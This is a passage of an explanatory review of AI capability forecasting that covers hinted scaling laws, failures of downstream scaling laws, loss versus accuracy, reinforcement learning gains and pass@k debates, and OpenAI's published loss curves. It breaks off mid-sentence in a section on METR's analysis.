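In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give the longest tested forecast from models that score near zero. They use hints to make a test gradually easier until even small models score above zero, then use those scores to forecast performance without help. A hint can be the opening part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words masked. In a third method, called logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model influences each token the small model writes.

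The forecaster tests every small model at many hint levels and fits one surface to all the scores:

$$\text{Acc}(C,H) = \max\Big(F,\; B+(A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)\Big)$$

*C* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, *H* is the hint level, and *σ(z)* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). *F* is the flat score that models get before the rise, and *A* and *B* are the upper and lower limits of the sigmoid. To forecast a larger model's unaided score, the forecaster enters that model's compute and sets *H* to zero.

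The method relies on a conversion rate between help and compute. Suppose *A* = 1, *B* = *F* = 0, *β<sub>1</sub>* = 2, *β<sub>2</sub>* = 8 and *β<sub>3</sub>* = −47.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | Half the solution | Three-quarters of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.01% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.1% | 4.7% | 27% |
| 10<sup>23</sup> (forecast) | 27% | 95% | 99% |

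In the two small models, an extra quarter of the solution raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Three-quarters of the solution should therefore raise it as much as a thousandfold increase. The 10<sup>20</sup> model's score with that hint is the forecast for the 10<sup>23</sup> model without hints. The small models' scores without hints would have provided almost no basis for a forecast.

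van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs. Every model below 10<sup>22</sup> scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, while the largest scored 25.9%. Using logit mixing and only models up to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, the hinted forecast was within 3 percentage points of the largest model's score. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10<sup>22</sup> reduced that error only to 12. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, on GSM8K and two harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

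This is the strongest result among these methods for forecasting a jump, because the models used for the fit had a thousandth of the target's compute and scored near zero. The test was still retrospective, since the team chose the shape of the surface after examining scores from all the models, including the large ones. Their main results also left out model families whose members all scored zero on a test, because prediction there would be trivial. Those cases matter for a warning system because they would show how often the method predicts a jump that doesn't happen.

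Chance differences between training runs also affected the forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the smaller Delphi models with different seeds and averaged their scores. The average error over nine choices of which models to include in the fit was 3.3 points with these averaged scores, compared with 10.2 points with only the original run at each level of compute.

The forecaster also has to know how to solve the task. Partial solutions and masking require a worked solution to every problem, and logit mixing requires a teacher that can already do the task. For Delphi, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full solution in its prompt. van Adrichem and colleagues expect solutions to become harder to get as models improve. For longer tasks, in which a model takes many actions, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt as a hint and letting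 the model finish it. They have not tried this or applied hints to safety tests.

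## How often do such predictions hold?

Researchers who introduce a forecasting method usually choose the tasks and models on which they test it, so their error figures may be too favourable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) instead examined results that another team had collected on 46 tasks. They found that 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed a simple curve that a forecaster could extend.

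### Five ways to fail

The results came from Gadre and colleagues, who in 2024 trained models of several sizes on different collections of text. The 46 tasks included familiar ones such as HellaSwag, BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions) and parts of BIG-bench. For each task, Lourie and colleagues checked whether the scores followed a curve such as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where *y* is the task score, *x* is the loss on held-out text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Plotted against *e<sup>cx</sup>*, such scores form a straight line. The other 28 tasks departed from it in five ways.

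| Kind of failure | What happens to scores as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | They get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | They change direction |
| Noisy | They improve, but with a wide scatter |
| Trendless | They show no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | They stay flat, then rise steeply |

Only the last kind is the jump that worries safety researchers, so the 61% failure rate overstates how often a new ability would surprise a forecaster. A breakthrough task may also be predictable with a different curve. The sigmoid that Bhagia and colleagues used could fit one well, as long as some of the models were already on the rising part.

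The 39% figure also measures how well a curve fits existing results. Lourie and colleagues did not hold out the largest models' scores and try to predict them, which could have produced a higher or lower success rate. The sample of 46 tasks is small. If they were randomly selected from all possible tasks, the true share of predictable ones could plausibly be anywhere between 25% and 53%.

### Trends that reverse

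The same models can show opposite trends depending on the text used to measure their loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to score much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models were ahead when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models were ahead when it was measured on code.

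A likely reason is that RedPajama contains code and C4 has very little. Two models could both score 60% on a reading test and have a loss of 2.8 on web pages, while on code the one that rarely saw any has a loss of 1.9 and the other has 1.2. A plot of score against web loss would put both models at the same point. A plot against code loss, though equally accurate, would make the first model seem to get the same score despite being much worse at prediction.

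Details of the test matter too. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that a second team, Magnusson and colleagues, had also used, and measured every model's loss on the same text. Three of the ten illustrate how the trends can differ:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices, and the teams also differed in their prompts and model architectures.
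- On BoolQ, Magnusson's results showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Gadre's models covered a wider range, and a trend appeared.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both sets of results, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise were very different.

Lourie and colleagues excluded one shared task, a test of social reasoning called SIQA, because the software that Gadre's team used marked wrong answers as correct. Problems like this one and the narrow range on BoolQ are fixable, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to "current practice". But forecasters have little assurance that a curve from someone else's experiment will hold in their own.

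### One question with four options

Even with a fixed setup, multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argue that this is because accuracy depends on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers, not only to the right one.

An example is the sentence "To make sugar, plants absorb water and ...", with the options carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen. The table shows invented probabilities for four models of increasing size. The probabilities are small because a model could continue the sentence in many other ways, such as with "sunlight". The two least likely options have equal probabilities. As before, a lower Brier score is better.

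| Model | Carbon dioxide (right) | Oxygen | Other two together | Loss on right answer | Right answer's share of the four | Brier score | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 50% | 0.34 | Right |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.22 | 40% | 0.62 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.53 | 40% | 0.62 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.83 | 64% | 0.19 | Right |

The loss on the right answer falls by about 0.69 at every step, a trend that a forecaster could easily extend. The marks, however, go from right to wrong and back to right, because the second model has learned that plants and oxygen are related but not yet how.

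Models 2 and 3 give the right answer a 40% share. If they had divided the other 60% equally among the three wrong options, each would have had 20% and the models would have been right. With four options, a share above 50% guarantees a correct answer and a share below 25% guarantees a wrong one. Between 25% and 50%, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they correlated training compute with the model's score at each stage of the calculation that leads from loss to accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Only about 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the probability among the listed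 options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The correlations weakened in the same order in more than 80% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

Converting the shares into Brier scores lost little more information, but it couldn't restore what was already lost. This qualifies the advice in Schaeffer's 2023 paper on emergence, where the Brier score smoothed out jumps in LaMDA's performance. The Brier column in the table shows that a metric can change smoothly and still be hard to forecast.

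Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out when a tester averages over many questions. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another can change the mark on a question, and nothing guarantees that an opposite change on another question will offset it. This is plausible if many questions invite the same mistake and models start making it at about the same size. But their measurements concern single questions, so they give little evidence of how often forecasts of an average fail, and Bhagia and colleagues did forecast average accuracy to within 2 points on four benchmarks.

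Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability a model assigns to every wrong option on every question. In their data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased, which gives the idea some support. However, for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues left the forecasting to future work.

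### When equal loss means equal ability

Forecasts from loss assume that two models with the same loss can do the same things. The best evidence for this comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. They related each model's loss on general text to its loss on the correct answers to tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, and found that the two usually followed a curve of the form

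$$L_{\text{test}} = K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

The two *E* terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach on general text and on the test answers, and *K* and *κ* are fitted constants. If two models lie on the same curve and have the same loss on general text, they also have the same loss on the test answers.

The team then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve. Changing the pretraining data moved them a long way, and even removing duplicate documents from the dataset The Pile caused a slight shift. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a network that processes text without attention, made little difference. Changing the tokenizer usually had a small effect, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost none. Some models that other researchers had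 trained fell off the expected curves, perhaps because they used the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, build on this result and make the stronger claim that loss "fully captures capability" when the data is fixed. They mostly assume this, but they also checked it on two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale the signals between layers. On several tasks, accuracy followed the same trend against loss in both versions. The models were tiny, with at most 134 million parameters, so the team had to choose tasks that models of that size can already partly do. The check therefore doesn't cover abilities that appear only at larger scales.

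The loss on correct answers also does not determine accuracy. As the plant question shows, two models can give the right answer the same probability and still receive different marks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured only the loss, and their Mamba models followed the curve on ARC-Challenge without ever scoring above chance.

Chance also complicates such predictions. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen runs, MMLU losses fell into clusters even when only the seed differed, so training on the same data did not guarantee equal ability on MMLU.

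### Same loss, different models

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, deliberately produced models with nearly the same loss but different task performance. They generated artificial text from known rules so they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. They trained models to fill in missing tokens until the loss was close to that minimum, then tested how well the models' internal activity could be used to classify features of the text.

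In one comparison, researchers trained two transformers with 235 million parameters each, one normally and the other with an added objective meant to damage its usefulness for later tasks. Their losses were 3.204 and 3.206, but the first scored 89.9% on one task and 49.2% on another, while the second scored 83.1% and 42.3%. A hypothetical lookup table that stored the correct probabilities had the minimum loss of 3.196 but scored only 71.2% and 39.7%.

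Two of the three ways to change task performance with little change in loss, training for longer and using a larger model, are ordinary choices. The third is training a model to be less useful, which nobody would do commercially. When Liu and colleagues continued training after the loss had levelled off, task performance kept improving. Larger models also outperformed smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2 to 7 percentage points depending on the dataset.

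They explain this by the flatness of the loss around a model's final parameters. In a flat region, small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that random variation between training batches keeps pushing a model towards flatter regions after it has reached the minimum loss. A larger network can represent flatter solutions than a smaller one can. In the comparison above, the loss curved more than twice as sharply around the deliberately damaged model as around the normal one.

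Liu's and Mayilvahanan's results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of ability. Mayilvahanan's team had models predict answers directly. Liu's team trained a new classifier on top of each model, and in some tests also adjusted the whole model. Two models that assign identical probabilities to every text must give identical answers to a prompt, but they may store information differently, and one may be easier to adapt. Equal loss is therefore a better guide to what base models can do when prompted than to what developers can train them to do afterwards.

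Liu's effect was also clearest near the minimum loss, which is unknown for real text. If large commercial models are approaching that minimum, loss could become less informative about them. The experiments on artificial text can't show whether this is happening.

Together, these studies support treating models with equal loss as equally capable only when they learned from the same data, their loss is measured on the same held-out text, and the tester prompts them in the same way. Competing companies rarely train their models on the same data, which limits comparisons between their loss curves.

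### Chemistry models that improved only on paper

In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) report that lower loss often failed to bring better performance in chemical language models, which learn from molecules written as strings of symbols. They trained models with up to 204 million parameters to fill in missing symbols, then used them to predict molecular properties in 36 tasks.

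Pretraining loss fell whenever they increased model size, data or training time. It also fell on the molecules in the tasks themselves, so the models really were better at predicting the relevant strings. Performance on the tasks was less regular:

- Larger models tended to do better.
- More data helped up to 2.7 billion tokens, but at 5.3 billion the gains shrank and some scores got worse.
- With longer training, the scores of finetuned models soon stopped improving. When the researchers kept the model fixed and trained only a simple classifier or predictor on top, performance tended to decline. On 26 of the 36 tasks, lower loss went with worse results by this second method.

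Average performance peaked during the first of four passes through the data. A larger model and a longer run both reduced the loss but affected performance differently, so two models could probably reach the same loss on the same data and differ in usefulness. Liu's measure of flatness kept improving during training while task performance levelled off or fell, so it didn't solve the problem.

These models are far smaller than commercial chatbots, and they are adapted to each task instead of prompted. Many chemical properties also depend on physics that a model may not need for filling in a missing symbol. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often forecasts fail for large language models. But it shows that a smoothly falling loss curve does not guarantee progress on the tasks people care about, even when the loss also falls on the text of those tasks.

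### What averaging and better measurement can repair

Forecasters could predict averages over many tasks instead of performance on individual tasks. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gadre's team found clearer trends when it combined results from dozens of benchmarks than in individual tasks. Averaging should help because independent errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 46 tasks each miss by about 10 points, and the misses are independent, the forecast for the average will miss by only about 1.5 points. But if all 46 forecasts depend on the same mistaken estimate of loss, averaging won't remove the shared error.

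Averages are useful for predicting general progress but much less useful for detecting a single dangerous ability. If one of the 46 scores jumps from 10% to 80%, the average rises by 1.5 points, which is within the usual forecasting error in this example.

Better measurement also helps with some failures. A forecaster can use the loss on correct answers to detect progress that accuracy hides, test models over a wider range of losses, and check the answer key. Tuning small models carefully also makes the loss itself easier to predict. When Lourie and colleagues (2026) varied training settings such as the learning rate, they could not see a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256.

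Long extrapolations remain uncertain even after tuning. The 2026 team fitted separate curves to different samples of well over a hundred runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because the samples gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss. The team also concludes that better metrics reduce the irregularity of task scores but do not eliminate it.

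### What error to assume

No single error rate covers every forecast, but the evidence supports different starting assumptions for different situations.

| What the forecaster knows | Reasonable starting assumption |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet about how this task scales | A simple curve based on loss will fail about three times in five |
| Smaller models with the same data and test format already show a clear trend | An average error of about 2 to 4 percentage points over a modest extrapolation |
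| All the smaller models score near chance | An error of about 20 points if the forecaster extends their ordinary scores |

The first figure comes from the 46 tasks. The second reflects the tests by Krajewski, Bhagia and their colleagues, in which some individual tasks did worse. The third is the median error that van Adrichem and colleagues found without hints.

A forecaster can move from the first row to the second by testing a series of small models, but the results apply only to the pretraining data and test format used. A developer that changes the pretraining data for its next model should return to the first row's assumption until it has tested small models trained on the new data.

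## What does pretraining loss miss?

Most of those forecasts concern base models, but people use models that have also been post-trained. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, so it doesn't reflect anything they do afterwards. If reinforcement learning then doubles a task score, the score will no longer match what evaluators predicted from the loss.

### Raising a score at fixed loss

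In reinforcement learning on maths or programming, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model maximises its reward by committing to the best option, whereas pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation the probability with which it occurs in text.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, demonstrated the difference between predicting game records and winning games. They trained small models on records of puzzle games in which a key usually opens a locked chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. For one kind of lock, after the key fails twice, there is a 57% chance that the lock has changed, and the scripted player in the records then chose the hammer 57% of the time. The base models gave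 the hammer a probability of 56%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 77%, which wins more games but predicts the records less well. At that decision, a model that gives the hammer 77% has an average loss of 0.78 nats on the records, compared with 0.68 for a model that gives it 57%.

Chain-of-thought reasoning and tools can raise a model's scores without changing its parameters or its pretraining loss. A model that writes out its working can build on each intermediate result instead of having to work out the answer in a single prediction. A model with a calculator can multiply two twelve-digit numbers correctly even if it would almost never predict the product on its own. Longer inference, which gives the model more tokens to work with, also leaves the parameters and loss unchanged.

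### How large the gains are

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems, and AIME is a harder competition for American school students.

| Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | 71.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 89.3% |
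| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 46.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME, 2022 to 2025 | 10.0% | 19.3% |

Most of the AIME gain came from a small number of token choices. The team let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Each one also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, and answers became almost twice as long. Even forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%.

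Reinforcement learning adds less to models that already reason at length. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the reasoning models their developers started from. On physics problems, with the token limit used in each model's training, reinforcement learning added about 5 percentage points on average.

When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from whether the model finished its answer in time. Yang selected problems on which the trained models did better than the starting models with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models scored 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. Their rise from 44% to 80% overstates the usual benefit of longer inference, because the selected problems were ones on which they had done badly under the tight limit.

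### What a pretraining budget can reach

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high post-training can raise scores for a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested 2,400 more models, covering releases from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they fitted a boundary that 98% of post-trained models should not exceed:

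$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta \log_{10} C)}}$$

*C* is the base model's training compute, *y<sub>0</sub>* is the boundary's lowest level, *L* is the height of its rise, and *a* and *β* set where the rise occurs and how steep it is. The team chose the 98th percentile because one unusual model can set the maximum. For example, one model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on a reasoning test, while the next best model with that base scored 36%.

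The team fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, up to March 2025. On four tests, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, more new models exceeded the boundary than intended, so the score developers could reach with a given amount of compute had risen. The same happened with instruction following, but to a lesser extent.

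Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on maths and following instructions. Post-training is therefore more likely to open a large gap on those tasks than on tests of knowledge. However, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, a post-training method, increased direct recall of facts in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

A separate analysis by model size shows larger increases. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% to 94% on the hard maths problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Post-training cannot explain all of the increase, because newer models of the same size are often trained on much more text. At about six operations per parameter per token, training a 13-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs for 1 trillion tokens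 and 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> for 20 trillion. The model trained on 20 trillion tokens would probably also have a lower pretraining loss.

Even comparing scores at equal compute does not hold loss fixed, because better data or training methods can lower the loss for the same compute. This comparison shows how much the achievable score has changed for a given amount of compute, but measuring how much post-training contributed requires comparing models built from the same base model.

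### The pass@k test

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes a model use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence comes from a measure called pass@*k*. A tester draws *k* answers to each problem and counts the problem as solved if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the expected result is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

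Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve one of the problems.

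*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

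Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model had solved maths problems by guessing, which sometimes works given enough attempts. They read its working on 25 of the hardest school maths problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

The base model also had low perplexity on answers written by the trained model, which suggests that it could easily have produced similar answers. This check used only two problems, with 16 answers to each. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model outperformed its base model at every *k*, so post-training that supplies new solutions can go beyond what the base model could find.

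Yang's comparison further supports Yue and colleagues. Yang counted the problems that the trained models solved but the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracted the problems for which the reverse was true. The difference was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. After drawing more answers and reading them, Yang confirmed only five.

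### Tasks the starting model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the strongest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by the colours on their tapes, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. The starting model, which had already had some post-training, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. They then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, and later only for complete success. After this training, the model solved essentially all of the test problems.

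Easier practice problems can also provide the first rewards. According to *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that could not solve hard search problems began to solve them when its training included easier ones.

Someone who agrees with Yue could reply that a rare success is still possible. The starting model failed at least 12,800 times on the 100 test problems, but that result is compatible with a success rate of one in 4,000. However, the claim becomes empty if any success rate counts, no matter how low. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, and they limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how rare a success can be before it no longer counts as an ability.

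Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that whether reinforcement learning adds a new ability depends on how often the base model already produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out each step separately. Reinforcement learning can make existing complete solutions more frequent, but if the model has only the separate steps, learning to combine them would be a new ability. In Qu's experiments with three small models, mastering every step was not enough for reinforcement learning to succeed when no complete solution appeared during training. A modest number of worked examples of the combination made some complete solutions appear, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

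*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that new abilities come from search, interaction or new information, and that reinforcement learning is one part of this process. This is consistent with the robot puzzles, where partial credit gave the model information that the pass-or-fail reward did not.

The fall in pass@*k* is not universal either. In one long training run described in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), success with many attempts dropped sharply during the first pass through the data, then rose slowly along with pass@1. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. But 32 attempts may be too few to reveal the reversal that Yue and colleagues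 saw.

### Can the base model's loss set an upper bound?

If Yue and colleagues are right, the share of problems that the base model solves at least once in many attempts is roughly the limit of what reinforcement learning can achieve. Training with each of six algorithms left the model far below that limit. Its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) was more than 40 percentage points lower than the share of problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

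A tester can estimate this limit by sampling many answers but cannot infer it from pretraining loss. Two base models could have the same average loss even if one solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts and the other once in 100,000. Qu cites theoretical work by Chen and colleagues (2025) showing that the success of later training depends on how much probability the base model gives to good answers, which cross-entropy loss alone does not capture. A more specific loss may help. Qu also cites Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that two measures taken after finetuning, loss on held-out examples and pass@*k* for large *k*, predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than pre-reinforcement-learning accuracy did.

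If the counterexamples are right, even extensive sampling of the base model does not give an upper bound on what it can do after post-training. The model may fail a task thousands of times and still learn to solve it if training gives partial credit, includes easier practice problems or runs longer. At best, an evaluator could estimate what a particular post-training method will achieve from that base model.

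On either view, abilities can improve while pretraining loss stays flat. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, for example, stayed nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An alarm that tracks only falling loss would miss this kind of improvement.

### Curves and jumps during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can follow a smooth curve of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate *R* after an amount *C* of reinforcement learning compute with

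$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R<sub>0</sub>* is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C<sub>mid</sub>* is the compute needed to reach half the gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, *C<sub>mid</sub>* is 4,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 1. Its pass rate is 45% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 16,000 and 58% after 64,000.

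For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000. The forecast applies only to the training method used, because some changes to the method raise the ceiling, the pass rate at which the curve levels off. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the curve's shape by proving, for the simplified case of a single training prompt, that benchmark scores approximately follow a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute.

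Khatri and colleagues' result does not rule out jumps in performance. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit to make the curves more stable, and they tested their forecasts against average performance on 1,000 problems from the same collection as the training problems. That average could hide sudden changes on individual problems, just as average pretraining loss can hide abrupt learning of individual tokens.

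In the robot puzzles, the share of programs that passed every test stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly. The all-or-nothing score may have exaggerated the jump. That explanation works less well for the locked chests, where Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used a continuous metric, the probability of switching tools. They tested nine rules of this kind in models that had rarely seen anyone switch in time. The model learned to switch for none of the rules in 138 of 210 training runs, for all nine in 53, and for some of them in only 19.

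They could predict the odds of success before reinforcement learning began. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same problem, and a group can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. The expected number of such groups is

$$S = \sum_{g}\left[1-(1-w_g)^{n}\right]$$

where *w<sub>g</sub>* is the base model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at the problem in group *g*, and *n* is the number of attempts per group. About 10 successful groups gave a one in ten chance of learning to switch, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave a nine in ten chance.

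Suppose a developer can run 102,400 attempts, 5% of problems have a changed lock, and the base model wins by switching in 2% of its attempts at those problems. If the attempts are split into groups of four, 1,280 groups have a changed lock, and about 99 of them should include at least one win. With groups of 256, only 20 have a changed lock. Nearly all of those should include a win, but 20 such groups are probably too few for the model to learn to switch. In the real experiment, 9 of 10 runs with groups of four learned to switch, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

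The count also predicted how many runs would learn the correct switch with more training. When that switch appeared in only one of every 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining data, no run learned it with the original training budget. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, compared with the formula's prediction of 15.1.

This forecast gives earlier warning than watching scores during reinforcement learning, and it uses the base model's success rate instead of its loss. However, the models had at most 85 million parameters, and the researchers knew which action to look for. The closest evidence for larger models comes from *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, which found that checkpoints with higher pass@*k* before reinforcement learning generally also had higher pass@*k* after it.

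## What do the loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic show?

AI companies usually treat the pretraining losses of their commercial models as trade secrets. In November 2026 OpenAI published its losses going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its curve on 4 December. OpenAI also proposed that developers agree on levels of loss they won't go below until they can better understand and monitor their models.

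### The losses at which abilities appeared

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and that prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning draw them out. He expects loss to stay informative longer than benchmarks, because the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed, held-out sample of its own code.

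The table lists the losses that Pachocki connects with particular abilities. The third column gives the probability that a model would have to assign to every correct token to get each loss.

| Loss | Perplexity | Probability per token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
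| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (forecast) | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities, as yet unknown |

These differences look small partly because much of any program is easy to predict. Suppose 80% of the tokens are easy ones, such as closing brackets and repeated names, with a loss of 0.05 each. The loss on the remaining tokens then has to fall from 4.35 to 3.60 for the overall loss to fall from 0.91 to 0.76. That doubles the typical probability the model gives those tokens, from 1.3% to 2.7%.

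Pachocki says these levels were "not at all clear a priori", so the table records past surprises and gives little evidence that loss can predict the next one. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, says nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear where on the chart.

The result at 0.76 is the most interesting because OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, so the breakthrough didn't come from introducing a new kind of test. But a model usually gets credit for an open problem only if its proof is complete, and earlier models may have been getting closer to complete proofs. Steady improvement in each step of a proof could produce the same sudden run of successes, as it did in GPT-3's arithmetic when answers were scored by exact match.

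Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in deep learning research, with AI systems finding many improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, describes the danger as a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with a lower loss are better at coming up with them. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe.

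### How sharp was the bend in 2026?

In their analysis of 24 November, Cotra and Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham, of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Their result amounts to

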